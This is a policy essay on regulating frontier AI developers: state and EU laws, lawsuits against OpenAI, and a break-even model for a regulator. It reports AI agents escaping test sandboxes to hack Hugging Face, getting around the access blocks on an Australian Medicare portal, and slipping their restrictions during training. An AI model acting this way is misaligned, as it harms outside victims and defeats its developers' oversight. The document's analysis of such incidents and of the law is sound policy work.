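State attorneys general have since shown that they don't need an AI statute to sue an AI company. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, alleging consumer protection violations, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. It sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026). By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot had hurt children, given dangerous medical advice or coached people to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

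These cases concern a product that millions of people use, and injuries that a court can examine. General law applies much less to a model that a company is still testing, because there are no customers to deceive and no product to recall. If a test goes wrong but causes little damage, the victim can recover little money, even if the same failure could have shut down a hospital. Near misses are the best warnings a developer will get, but liability therefore gives it only a weak reason to learn from them.

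The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks into one while doing a task that nobody thought would involve hacking, prosecutors may not find anyone who had the required intent.

### From training to aftermath

A few laws deal specifically with frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which must cover their own use of their models as well as public releases, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced would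 replace all three with federal rules, but it had not reached the House floor.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | No frontier AI statute |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | None |
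| Training | Developer must tell the Commission that a model will cross the threshold | Published framework must cover the security of unreleased parameters | Published framework | No specific duty |
| Internal use | Mostly outside the law before a model goes on the market | Framework must cover it, and the state receives regular risk summaries | Published framework | No specific duty |
| Release | Developer must test the model and reduce serious risks | Developer must publish its risk assessments | Developer must publish its risk assessments | Voluntary testing |
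| Incident | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | No general duty on AI developers |
| Aftermath | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on the model's sale | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Lawsuits, FTC action, or prosecution if someone had the required intent |

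In the United States, no statute requires developers to show anyone a finished model before releasing it, so the Commerce Department had to improvise with an export letter when it wanted Fable withdrawn. A state can punish a company for ignoring its own framework, but the maximum fine is modest. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

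The EU has much stronger powers over models on sale, but the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The code of practice partly makes up for this by asking developers to assess risks throughout a model's life. Still, the EU's legal powers are weakest in the months before release, when a developer may be using its most capable model internally with fewer safeguards than the public version will have.

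The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) described SB 53 as covering autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour by models, but the statute sets a higher bar. A loss of control counts only if it causes injury or death. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A successful cyberattack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage might not qualify.

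### The breach of Hugging Face

That kind of attack occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The company's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators thought the models were looking for material to help them with the test. The only customer content the models reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

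Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI did. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, yet for at least a week after the attack began it apparently did not know what they had done.

Few of the laws in the table could have helped. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the EU's enforcement powers would not begin for a few weeks. SB 53 applied to OpenAI, but the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. California could try to use the deception clause if it can show that the models hid their behaviour from OpenAI. Otherwise, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, even though it was the best-known AI safety incident of the year.

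California could also ask whether OpenAI had followed its published framework, but when it sued, it relied mainly on older law. In August, California was one of many states questioning OpenAI, and a coalition of 15 attorneys general demanded answers from the company (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then subpoenaed OpenAI. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October.

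He sued on 16 November. His first claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other people's systems. His second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on either claim.

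People who think existing law is enough can point out that California acted within four months, using laws written long before anyone had built an AI agent. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators about more than 80. The public learned of the larger number only because an official had the power to demand it, though not all of the incidents were successful attacks and some may have been trivial.

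The remedies fit the problem less well. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total, and it could also order OpenAI to give up profits.

The order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter most. But a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, with no technical standard in the law and no staff to check whether the company was complying. If California won, one company would be under court-ordered rules several months after the event, and its competitors would not know whether the same rules applied to them.

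### The Australian Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests for information, the agent found a way around the restrictions. It reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

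The breach happened on 18 June, American time. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI said it spent the last month of that delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman in early September, but OpenAI did not officially tell his government about the breach until a week later.

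OpenAI emailed its notice to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament show that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the message for almost 36 hours and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

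A duty to report quickly would have solved only part of this. OpenAI did not know about the breach for 54 of the 84 days, and a reporting deadline would not have started during that time. Shortening that period would have required better monitoring of agents during tests. The Australian government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion. A 15-day limit like the one in California's SB 53 would have halved the remaining 30 days, but SB 53 directs reports to the state's own emergency office. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act gives a foreign victim a general right to hear from the developer. Ordinary data-breach laws don't either, because they usually require the organisation that held the data to notify people.

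Australia decided that existing law was enough. Its national AI plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*. The plan created the AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no legal powers. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, praised the government for looking for specific gaps before writing new laws. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist, compared the approach to regulating drones with road rules.

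Most of the 64 specialists who took part in a 2025 "stress test" of Australian law found it inadequate for all five AI threats they considered, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). They thought existing agencies could handle AI in medical devices and aircraft, but that nobody was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. The results of surveys like this depend heavily on who takes part, and the experts' predicted death tolls were guesses. But their point about responsibility proved right the following June, when the developer was in one country, the victim in another, and no Australian regulator supervised the model.

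The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation, and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* stated that the agent had broken no current law, but nobody has tested this in court, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese avoided the question. Australia's hacking laws generally require a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised, which would be hard to show here.

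In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to create an AI safety regulator, require rapid incident reports and independent model assessments, and consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. This "failure to prevent" offence would address the problem of intent, because prosecutors would examine the company's precautions instead of the agent's state of mind. Parliament will not see the legislation until 2027.

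Officials described the incident's direct effects as minor, so it is weak evidence that AI agents are about to cause a catastrophe, but it is stronger evidence that existing law is inadequate. The Australian government had been trying to attract AI companies and had decided that it did not need AI legislation, yet it changed its mind within a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of breaches by their agents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, an article in the Czech trade publication Computertrends.

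### What the companies have promised

Companies can also commit to precautions that no law requires. For more than two years, Anthropic had the clearest commitment of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

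One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic's willingness to pause now depends on how close its competitors are, which shows that a voluntary pledge offers little assurance when people would most want to rely on it.

A disclosure law would not have prevented this retreat. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can see the change and use the justification to embarrass the company, but the law sets no minimum standard for the framework.

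President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is more demanding than most published policies. Each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

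But nobody has to comply with the accord. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and use the word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. Its author, who used to negotiate security agreements with foreign investors for the US government, writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise.

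The wording also weakens the one way existing law could enforce the accord. If a company says it has a particular safeguard and doesn't, a state can sue it for deceiving the public, as California is now trying to do with OpenAI's statements about testing. If the company only says what it believes companies should do, a prosecutor has almost nothing to disprove. Specific voluntary promises are therefore easier to enforce than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to be vague.

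### What OpenAI did without an order

OpenAI's conduct after July is the best evidence for trusting companies to restrain themselves. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent escaped its restrictions again, this time during a training run, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models. Days later The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

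No court or agency had ordered these delays. They were too costly to be mere gestures, and they suggest that competition does not always override safety. A regulator with the power to block releases might have taken longer to reach the same decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI ran the tests and had the results first.

The pauses came under unusual pressure, though. By August, the Hugging Face breach was world news and a coalition of states was demanding answers, so OpenAI had good commercial and legal reasons to be seen acting, on top of any concern its executives felt. The Medicare breach better shows what the company does when outsiders don't know anything is wrong. OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a public inbox. That was still better than saying nothing, which would have been legal in most places.

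The September escape also raises doubts about how well OpenAI could judge its own repairs, because it happened after the company had introduced what it called security hardening. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, OpenAI had resumed training with a monitoring system that could raise an alarm but not stop the run. An outside inspector might also have missed the flaw, but would not have been under pressure to keep a product on schedule.

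This is one company's record over a few months, and it can't show how a poorer or more reckless developer would behave. It does suggest that OpenAI was better at stopping work once a danger was public than at disclosing dangers the public had not noticed. OpenAI has said it will resume the paused work when it is confident that it has additional safeguards in place. The company will make that judgment itself, and no American official has clear legal authority to inspect the safeguards first.

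## How to weigh the two kinds of failure

Gaps in the law justify a new regulator only if the good done by filling them would outweigh the harm the regulator does in other ways. Critics predict two kinds of harm that seem to conflict, because they describe an agency that is too inept to judge AI but powerful enough to oppress people.

### Whether one agency can be both inept and oppressive

The two charges are compatible up to a point, because judging a model and coercing its developer take different abilities. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, computing power and careful testing, but a letter may be enough to make a company withdraw it, as the Fable order showed. The telephone-records programme covered nearly every American, even though a federal watchdog found little evidence that it worked.

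Whole governments can be like this. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lecture 6*, uses the name "Paper Leviathan" for a state that dominates its society but provides very few public services. (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state.)

Mass surveillance takes a lot of competence. Somebody has to collect, store and search the records, then send officers to act on the results. An agency that can't find an unregistered data centre can't watch everyone who uses a chatbot. At most, a weak agency could gather records that a stronger one later exploits.

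Critics have a stronger argument when they present the two charges as a dilemma, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in arguing that licensing would be either ineffective or draconian. That argument is consistent, but it succeeds only if no regulator between those extremes would be both reasonably effective and reasonably restrained.

### A break-even test

A simple comparison makes the trade-off explicit. Create the regulator if

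*e · p · L > q · A + c*

- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe over some period without the regulator, and *L* is what the catastrophe would cost.
- *e* is the share of that risk that the regulator would remove.
- *q* is the added chance, over the same period, that the regulator leads to entrenched abuse of power, meaning abuse that courts, elections and the press fail to correct. *A* is what that abuse would cost.
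- *c* covers ordinary costs, such as salaries, paperwork and delayed products.

The left side is the expected harm the regulator prevents, and the right side is the expected harm it causes plus its running costs.

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 5%, *q* is 0.5%, entrenched abuse would be as bad as the catastrophe (*A* = *L*), and *c* is 0.1% of *L*. The right side is then 0.6% of *L*. The whole risk is 5% of *L*, so the regulator has to remove 0.6 ÷ 5, or 12%, of it to break even. With these numbers, a regulator could be worth having even if it left seven-eighths of the risk in place.

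| Change to the example | Share of the risk the regulator must remove |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| *p* is 20% | 3% |
| *p* is 1% | 60% |
| *p* is 0.5% | 120%, so no regulator could pass |
| *q* is 0.05% | 3% |
| *q* is 2% | 42% |
| Abuse is a tenth as bad as the catastrophe | 3% |
| Abuse is ten times as bad as the catastrophe | 102%, so no regulator could pass |
| *c* is 1% of *L* | 30% |

If *p* and *q* both double, the answer falls only from 12% to 11%. It depends mostly on how likely one disaster is relative to the other, so a person who thinks both are remote may reach the same conclusion as someone who is very worried about both.

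How hard it is for a regulator to reach 12% depends on how many things have to go right. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from developers the regulator covers, its tests reveal the danger half the time, officials then act in time in 70% of cases, and their action works in 60% of those. Multiplying these figures shows that the regulator would prevent 12.6% of the risk, just above the threshold. The evidence on whether governments can judge frontier AI bears mainly on how often tests reveal the danger, but a regulator can also fail because officials don't act in time. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mentions software that correctly identified fraudulent companies for a tax department, which had no clear process for acting on the warnings. If officials acted in time in only 35% of cases, the total would drop to 6.3%. But the calculation ignores deterrence,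 as some developers would take more care because they might be inspected.

### Comparing real institutions

The economist Harold Demsetz warned in 1969 against judging a flawed arrangement by comparing it with an ideal one. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare "alternative real institutional arrangements" instead (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, 2023). He was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had shown how a free market might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib, Demsetz conceded that ideal government intervention might help but pointed out that Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would.

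Both sides make this mistake about AI. Some supporters of a regulator list the labs' failures, then imagine a regulator with plenty of experts and no political interference. Some critics list the failures of the FDA and the aviation regulator, then imagine that without an AI regulator developers would be careful and the government would leave them alone. Demsetz counted the belief that "people could be different" among the fallacies associated with the nirvana approach, and any plan that depends on officials never favouring their allies rests on that belief. The mistake is easy to make. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz himself of making it in an article on property rights two years before his warning.

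Following Demsetz's advice means comparing possible regulators with one another, as well as with having no regulator. The next table compares four hypothetical regulators of increasing power. It keeps *p* at 5%, *A* equal to *L* and *c* at 0.1% of *L*. The last three columns are percentages of *L*.

| Regulator | *e* | *q* | Harm prevented | Harm caused, plus costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
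| Weak | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Moderate | 20% | 0.3% | 1.00 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| Strong | 30% | 1% | 1.50 | 1.10 | +0.40 |
| Sweeping | 35% | 3% | 1.75 | 3.10 | −1.35 |

The critics' dilemma would be sound if the weak and sweeping regulators were the only choices. The strong regulator is better than none, so a supporter could defend it honestly, but it is worse than the moderate one because its extra powers prevent additional harm equal to 0.5% of *L* and cause additional harm equal to 0.7%.

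Testing each power separately therefore makes sense. With these values for *p*, *A* and *L*, a power that raises the chance of entrenched abuse by one percentage point has to remove at least another 20 percentage points of the catastrophic risk. An incident-reporting duty might easily pass that test even if a licensing power in the same bill failed it.

### How much danger a regulator would add

*q* is only the risk that the regulator adds. If a government had a 3% chance of entrenching itself through the abuse of AI without a regulator and 3.5% with one, *q* would be 0.5%. The risk without a regulator is certainly above zero, since American officials used procurement and export law against Anthropic in 2026 without any AI regulator. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) found AI systems in liberal democracies with features that enable authoritarian practices, including Flock Safety's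 privately run network of licence-plate cameras. Critics can't blame such systems on a regulator that doesn't exist yet. But a government that already has them could do more with a new set of records, so a high risk without a regulator doesn't guarantee a low *q*.

A regulator might even reduce the danger if Congress also restricted the vaguer powers that officials now use. If the two effects cancelled out, *q* would be zero, and the regulator in the first example would have to remove only 2% of the risk.

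Abuse becomes entrenched only if the usual remedies fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because one must also explain why the mechanisms of correction would not work. The 0.5% in the example could stand for a 5% chance of serious abuse multiplied by a 10% chance that nobody reverses it. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that writers on humanity's far future underestimate how well democratic market societies have steered past predicted crises. If that is right, *q* is small. But a society that is good at correcting its government may also be good at correcting its companies, which would lower *p*, though it would have less time to respond to a contagious pathogen than to a slow drift into autocracy.

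The economic historian Robert Higgs is less optimistic about correction. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), he describes a "ratchet effect" in which a frightened public demands action, the government expands, and after the emergency it shrinks again, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. Some emergency agencies and laws survive, court decisions become precedents, and people get used to a more powerful state. His 1987 book traced the growth of the US federal government mainly to the two world wars and the Great Depression, and Econlib adds the surveillance that followed the September 11 attacks as a later example.

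Nobody can observe how large a government would have become without a crisis, so any estimate of the ratchet's size is partly guesswork. The expiry of section 215 in 2020 is consistent with a ratchet, since Higgs expects governments to give up some of what they gain in a crisis.

The ratchet can make a regulator look worse or better. It looks worse if the agency outlasts the danger that justified it. At a 0.05% chance of entrenched abuse each year, the risk adds up to about 0.5% over ten years and about 2% over forty. If the danger passed after the first ten years, the last thirty would add risk without benefit, and the break-even share in the example would rise from 12% to 42%.

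But an AI catastrophe would itself be a crisis. Higgs notes that officials respond to emergencies partly with plans they already have, and that most of the Patriot Act consisted of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted. Suppose half of all AI catastrophes also led to entrenched abuse. The average loss per catastrophe would then be one and a half times *L*, and the break-even share would fall from 12% to 8%. People who fear the state most therefore have another reason to want catastrophes prevented.

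### Whether effectiveness and danger rise together

A team with the right to inspect any data centre without notice could catch more violations, but it could also harass more companies. In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2023) similarly model state capacity as something that is productive but also helps elites control society. If *e* and *q* always rose together, every gain in safety would come with some loss of freedom.

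Acemoglu and Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* offers a way to avoid both failures. It argues that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. Without a state, people avoid violence only by submitting to restrictive customs, which the book calls a "cage of norms", according to MIT News. They live under despotism if nobody can check the state. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two, where state and society grow stronger together. The book calls this race between them the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place.

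In the corridor, opposition can make a state more capable. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* that the greatest capacity develops in states that constantly compete with civil society, rather than in despotic ones. An AI regulator might work similarly. Developers would probably share more information with an agency if a court could stop it from misusing that information, so judicial review could raise *e* while lowering *q*.

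In getAbstract's interview *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*, one of the book's authors recalls that the economist Friedrich Hayek expected the growth of the twentieth-century state to end liberty. The author says it did not because citizens became more active and vigilant. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every new agency leads to tyranny, but it does not guarantee that liberty will survive. A Cato Institute review explains that whenever the state gains power, society must gain power too just to stay in the corridor.

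AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Bullock and his co-authors, including Séb Krier, who later criticised Plan A, apply the corridor to AI that equals or exceeds people at every decision-making task. They worry that it could give the state unprecedented surveillance, and also that private groups with the same technology could become too strong for any government to control. On that view, someone who cares about liberty can't assume that a weak state is safe.

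The corridor's edges haven't been measured, so it can't provide a value for *q*. Songhori (2026) points out in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* that the book describes countries' paths but plots none of them. He had four language models score twelve countries on the power of state and society. The models put most countries where the book does, but they had probably been trained on the same histories. For most countries, the changes they recorded in state power were almost unrelated to those in an expert index, partly because the index measured only control of territory.

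### The value of waiting

Congress could also wait to decide, instead of creating a regulator now or ruling one out for good. Waiting is valuable if it brings information. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay against licensing, argues that officials will have a better idea of which research threatens humanity when the threat is closer.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 1% or 9%, each equally likely, and Congress would learn which by waiting a year. A regulator that removes 20% of the risk at a total cost of 0.6% of *L* would have an average net benefit of 0.4% of *L* if Congress created it now. If Congress waited, it would create the regulator only in the dangerous case, where the net benefit is 1.2% of *L*. That case has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth 0.6% of *L* on average, more than acting now. Waiting remains better unless the chance that it will be too late to regulate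 by the end of the year is more than one in three.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the option to restrain AI. It focuses particularly on models that can automate AI research, because they could improve algorithms quickly just by running, and limits on new training might then come too late. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock conclude that anyone who believes AI could transform society should support radical efforts to preserve the government's options. But those options are powers held in reserve, and they add to *q* even while nobody uses them.

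The most developed mathematical treatment of learning and delay comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt it only when

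*today's gain > μ · λ · η · D*

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, *η* is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and *D* is the long-run value of the lost output and damage. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ* slightly. In the paper's main example, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, so *μ* falls to about 8% after twenty such years and 3% after forty.

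As *μ* falls, more industries should adopt the technology, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, complete adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology lets output grow by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it allows 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because its misuse would do more damage, and because a short delay gives up little when so much of the benefit lies in the distant future. When the potential damage is small, a better technology should spread faster. Companies left to themselves would adopt too quickly, since they don't pay for all the harm.

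These timetables are illustrations. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to include lesser disasters. Their model also concerns the use of AI across industries, while a frontier regulator would supervise the companies that build it. A year without serious incidents from one AI system provides limited reassurance about a much more capable successor.

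More importantly for this comparison, the regulator in their model is an ideal planner who counts output and damage and never abuses power, so *q* is zero in the notation above. Demsetz criticised this kind of omission. The model gives good reason to think a careful planner would slow the riskiest uses, but it can't show whether an actual government should have the power to do so.

The case for waiting also depends on whether companies would publish their failures without a regulator, because Congress may learn very little from a year of waiting if they keep them private. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can be released immediately or needs a controlled experiment, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. In their model this produces the best possible outcome, but in practice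 it would require tests that reveal the danger and an agency with the power to withdraw a product.

### Precaution on both sides

Some people would rather follow the precautionary principle than make these calculations. Law & Liberty describes a version in which the government must act against a substantial possible harm even if the evidence is speculative, and innovators must show that their work is safe. Licensing applies this to AI by making developers prove that a model is safe before they build or release it.

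An opponent of regulation can use the same principle. A powerful agency with authority over a general-purpose technology is also an innovation that might do irreversible harm, so its supporters should first have to prove that no future government could abuse it. They can't prove that, just as no developer can prove that a frontier model is safe. The principle then forbids both the model and the regulator, so no regulator would exist to enforce the ban on the model.

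Law & Liberty makes a related argument that the principle is self-refuting, because blocking innovation creates its own risks. For example, AI might help stop a pandemic or an asteroid. But those benefits are at least as speculative as the dangers. The essay also responded to Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, so it predates the strongest evidence of harm. It called the dangers of new AI systems "inherently speculative", which is no longer true of hacking after the breach of Hugging Face.

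Precaution is easier to apply when only one of the possible mistakes is permanent. A developer can usually recover from a three-month delay to a harmless model, but no one can undo the release of a dangerous model's parameters, so it makes sense to accept some unnecessary delays. By the same reasoning, Congress should be far more reluctant to build a permanent system for reading everyone's chatbot conversations than to require a few developers to report accidents.

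### Uncertainty and who bears the harm

Nobody knows *p* or *q* to within a factor of ten. If *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 20% and *q* from 0.05% to 2%, the share of risk that a regulator must remove in the example ranges from less than 1% to 210%, which is impossible. People at opposite ends of those ranges can't settle their argument with this calculation, but they can use it to find which number they disagree about and whether a smaller disagreement would change the decision.

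Multiplying averages can also overstate a regulator's benefit. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out fairly tame or extremely capable. If it is tame, the risk is 1% and a regulator could remove 30% of it. If it is extremely capable, the risk is 9% and a regulator could remove only 5% of it. Multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness gives a benefit of about 0.9% of *L*, which exceeds the regulator's cost of 0.6%. The true average benefit is under 0.4%, because the regulator is least effective where the risk is greatest. Anyone who expects AI to outwit its overseers should therefore be careful about citing that danger as a reason for ordinary oversight.

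The formula also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. An engineered pandemic could kill people in every country, most of whom cannot vote in American elections. Abuse by an American agency would fall mainly on Americans, especially dissidents, immigrants and companies out of favour with the president. Counting everyone equally could make *L* much larger than *A*, which favours regulation. A member of Congress who counts only Americans would get a smaller *L*, and so would need a more effective regulator to justify the same powers.

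Some people also consider it worse for a government to persecute its own citizens than for criminals to do them equal harm. They can express that by choosing a larger *A*, though no evidence about AI can determine how much larger.

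## Designs that would close gaps with less state power

Congress can divide the work of finding dangers, setting standards, judging models and stopping them among companies, private inspectors, insurers, courts and the states, rather than give it all to a single agency. Several laws and bills from 2026 divide the work this way, and their wording determines how much power the federal executive has.

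### Reporting accidents

Incident reporting lets officials learn about dangers without controlling what a company builds. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe one had happened. If the incident put lives at imminent risk, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of delay would count as a separate violation.

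The bill covers any loss of control, whereas California's SB 53 covers one only if it causes injury or death. OpenAI disclosed the Australian Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it. With a 72-hour limit, it would have been 27 days late and could have faced up to $27 million in penalties. OpenAI might have contested them, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and the company said it spent that month establishing the facts. The report would also have gone to the US government rather than Australia's.

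A company can't report what its agents have done if it never checks. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. Congress could require developers to log what their agents do during tests and keep the logs for a fixed period. The logs would cover the company's own experiments, not customers' conversations, so they would have little effect on privacy.

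The bill also covers some of the period before release. Every three months, large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Officials could then learn about a dangerous model while only its developer was using it.

### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would base reporting requirements on the company rather than the individual model. A company's duties might begin when its annual spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

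Their best evidence against compute thresholds is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Models of this type also do better when they get more computing time to answer a question, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count.

Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Developers restart failed runs from an earlier point and use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that work counts. Suppose a developer uses a regulated model to find a more efficient design, then trains a successor that falls below the threshold. Regulating the company instead of each model would cover both, so lawmakers would not have to decide whether the same duties apply to the successor.

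Company rules can also deal with dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or leaks a secret training method. The rules are also less likely to end up covering universities and hobbyists, because better algorithms don't push anyone over a spending threshold. For the same reason, the rules wouldn't cover a small company that cheaply matched last year's frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this gap because they think the main task for now is to learn about new risks early, and those tend to appear first at the largest developers.

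The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of threshold.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, and disclose major owners |
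| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

The two upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a lab that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's proposal, described below, avoids this by including companies that pass either test.

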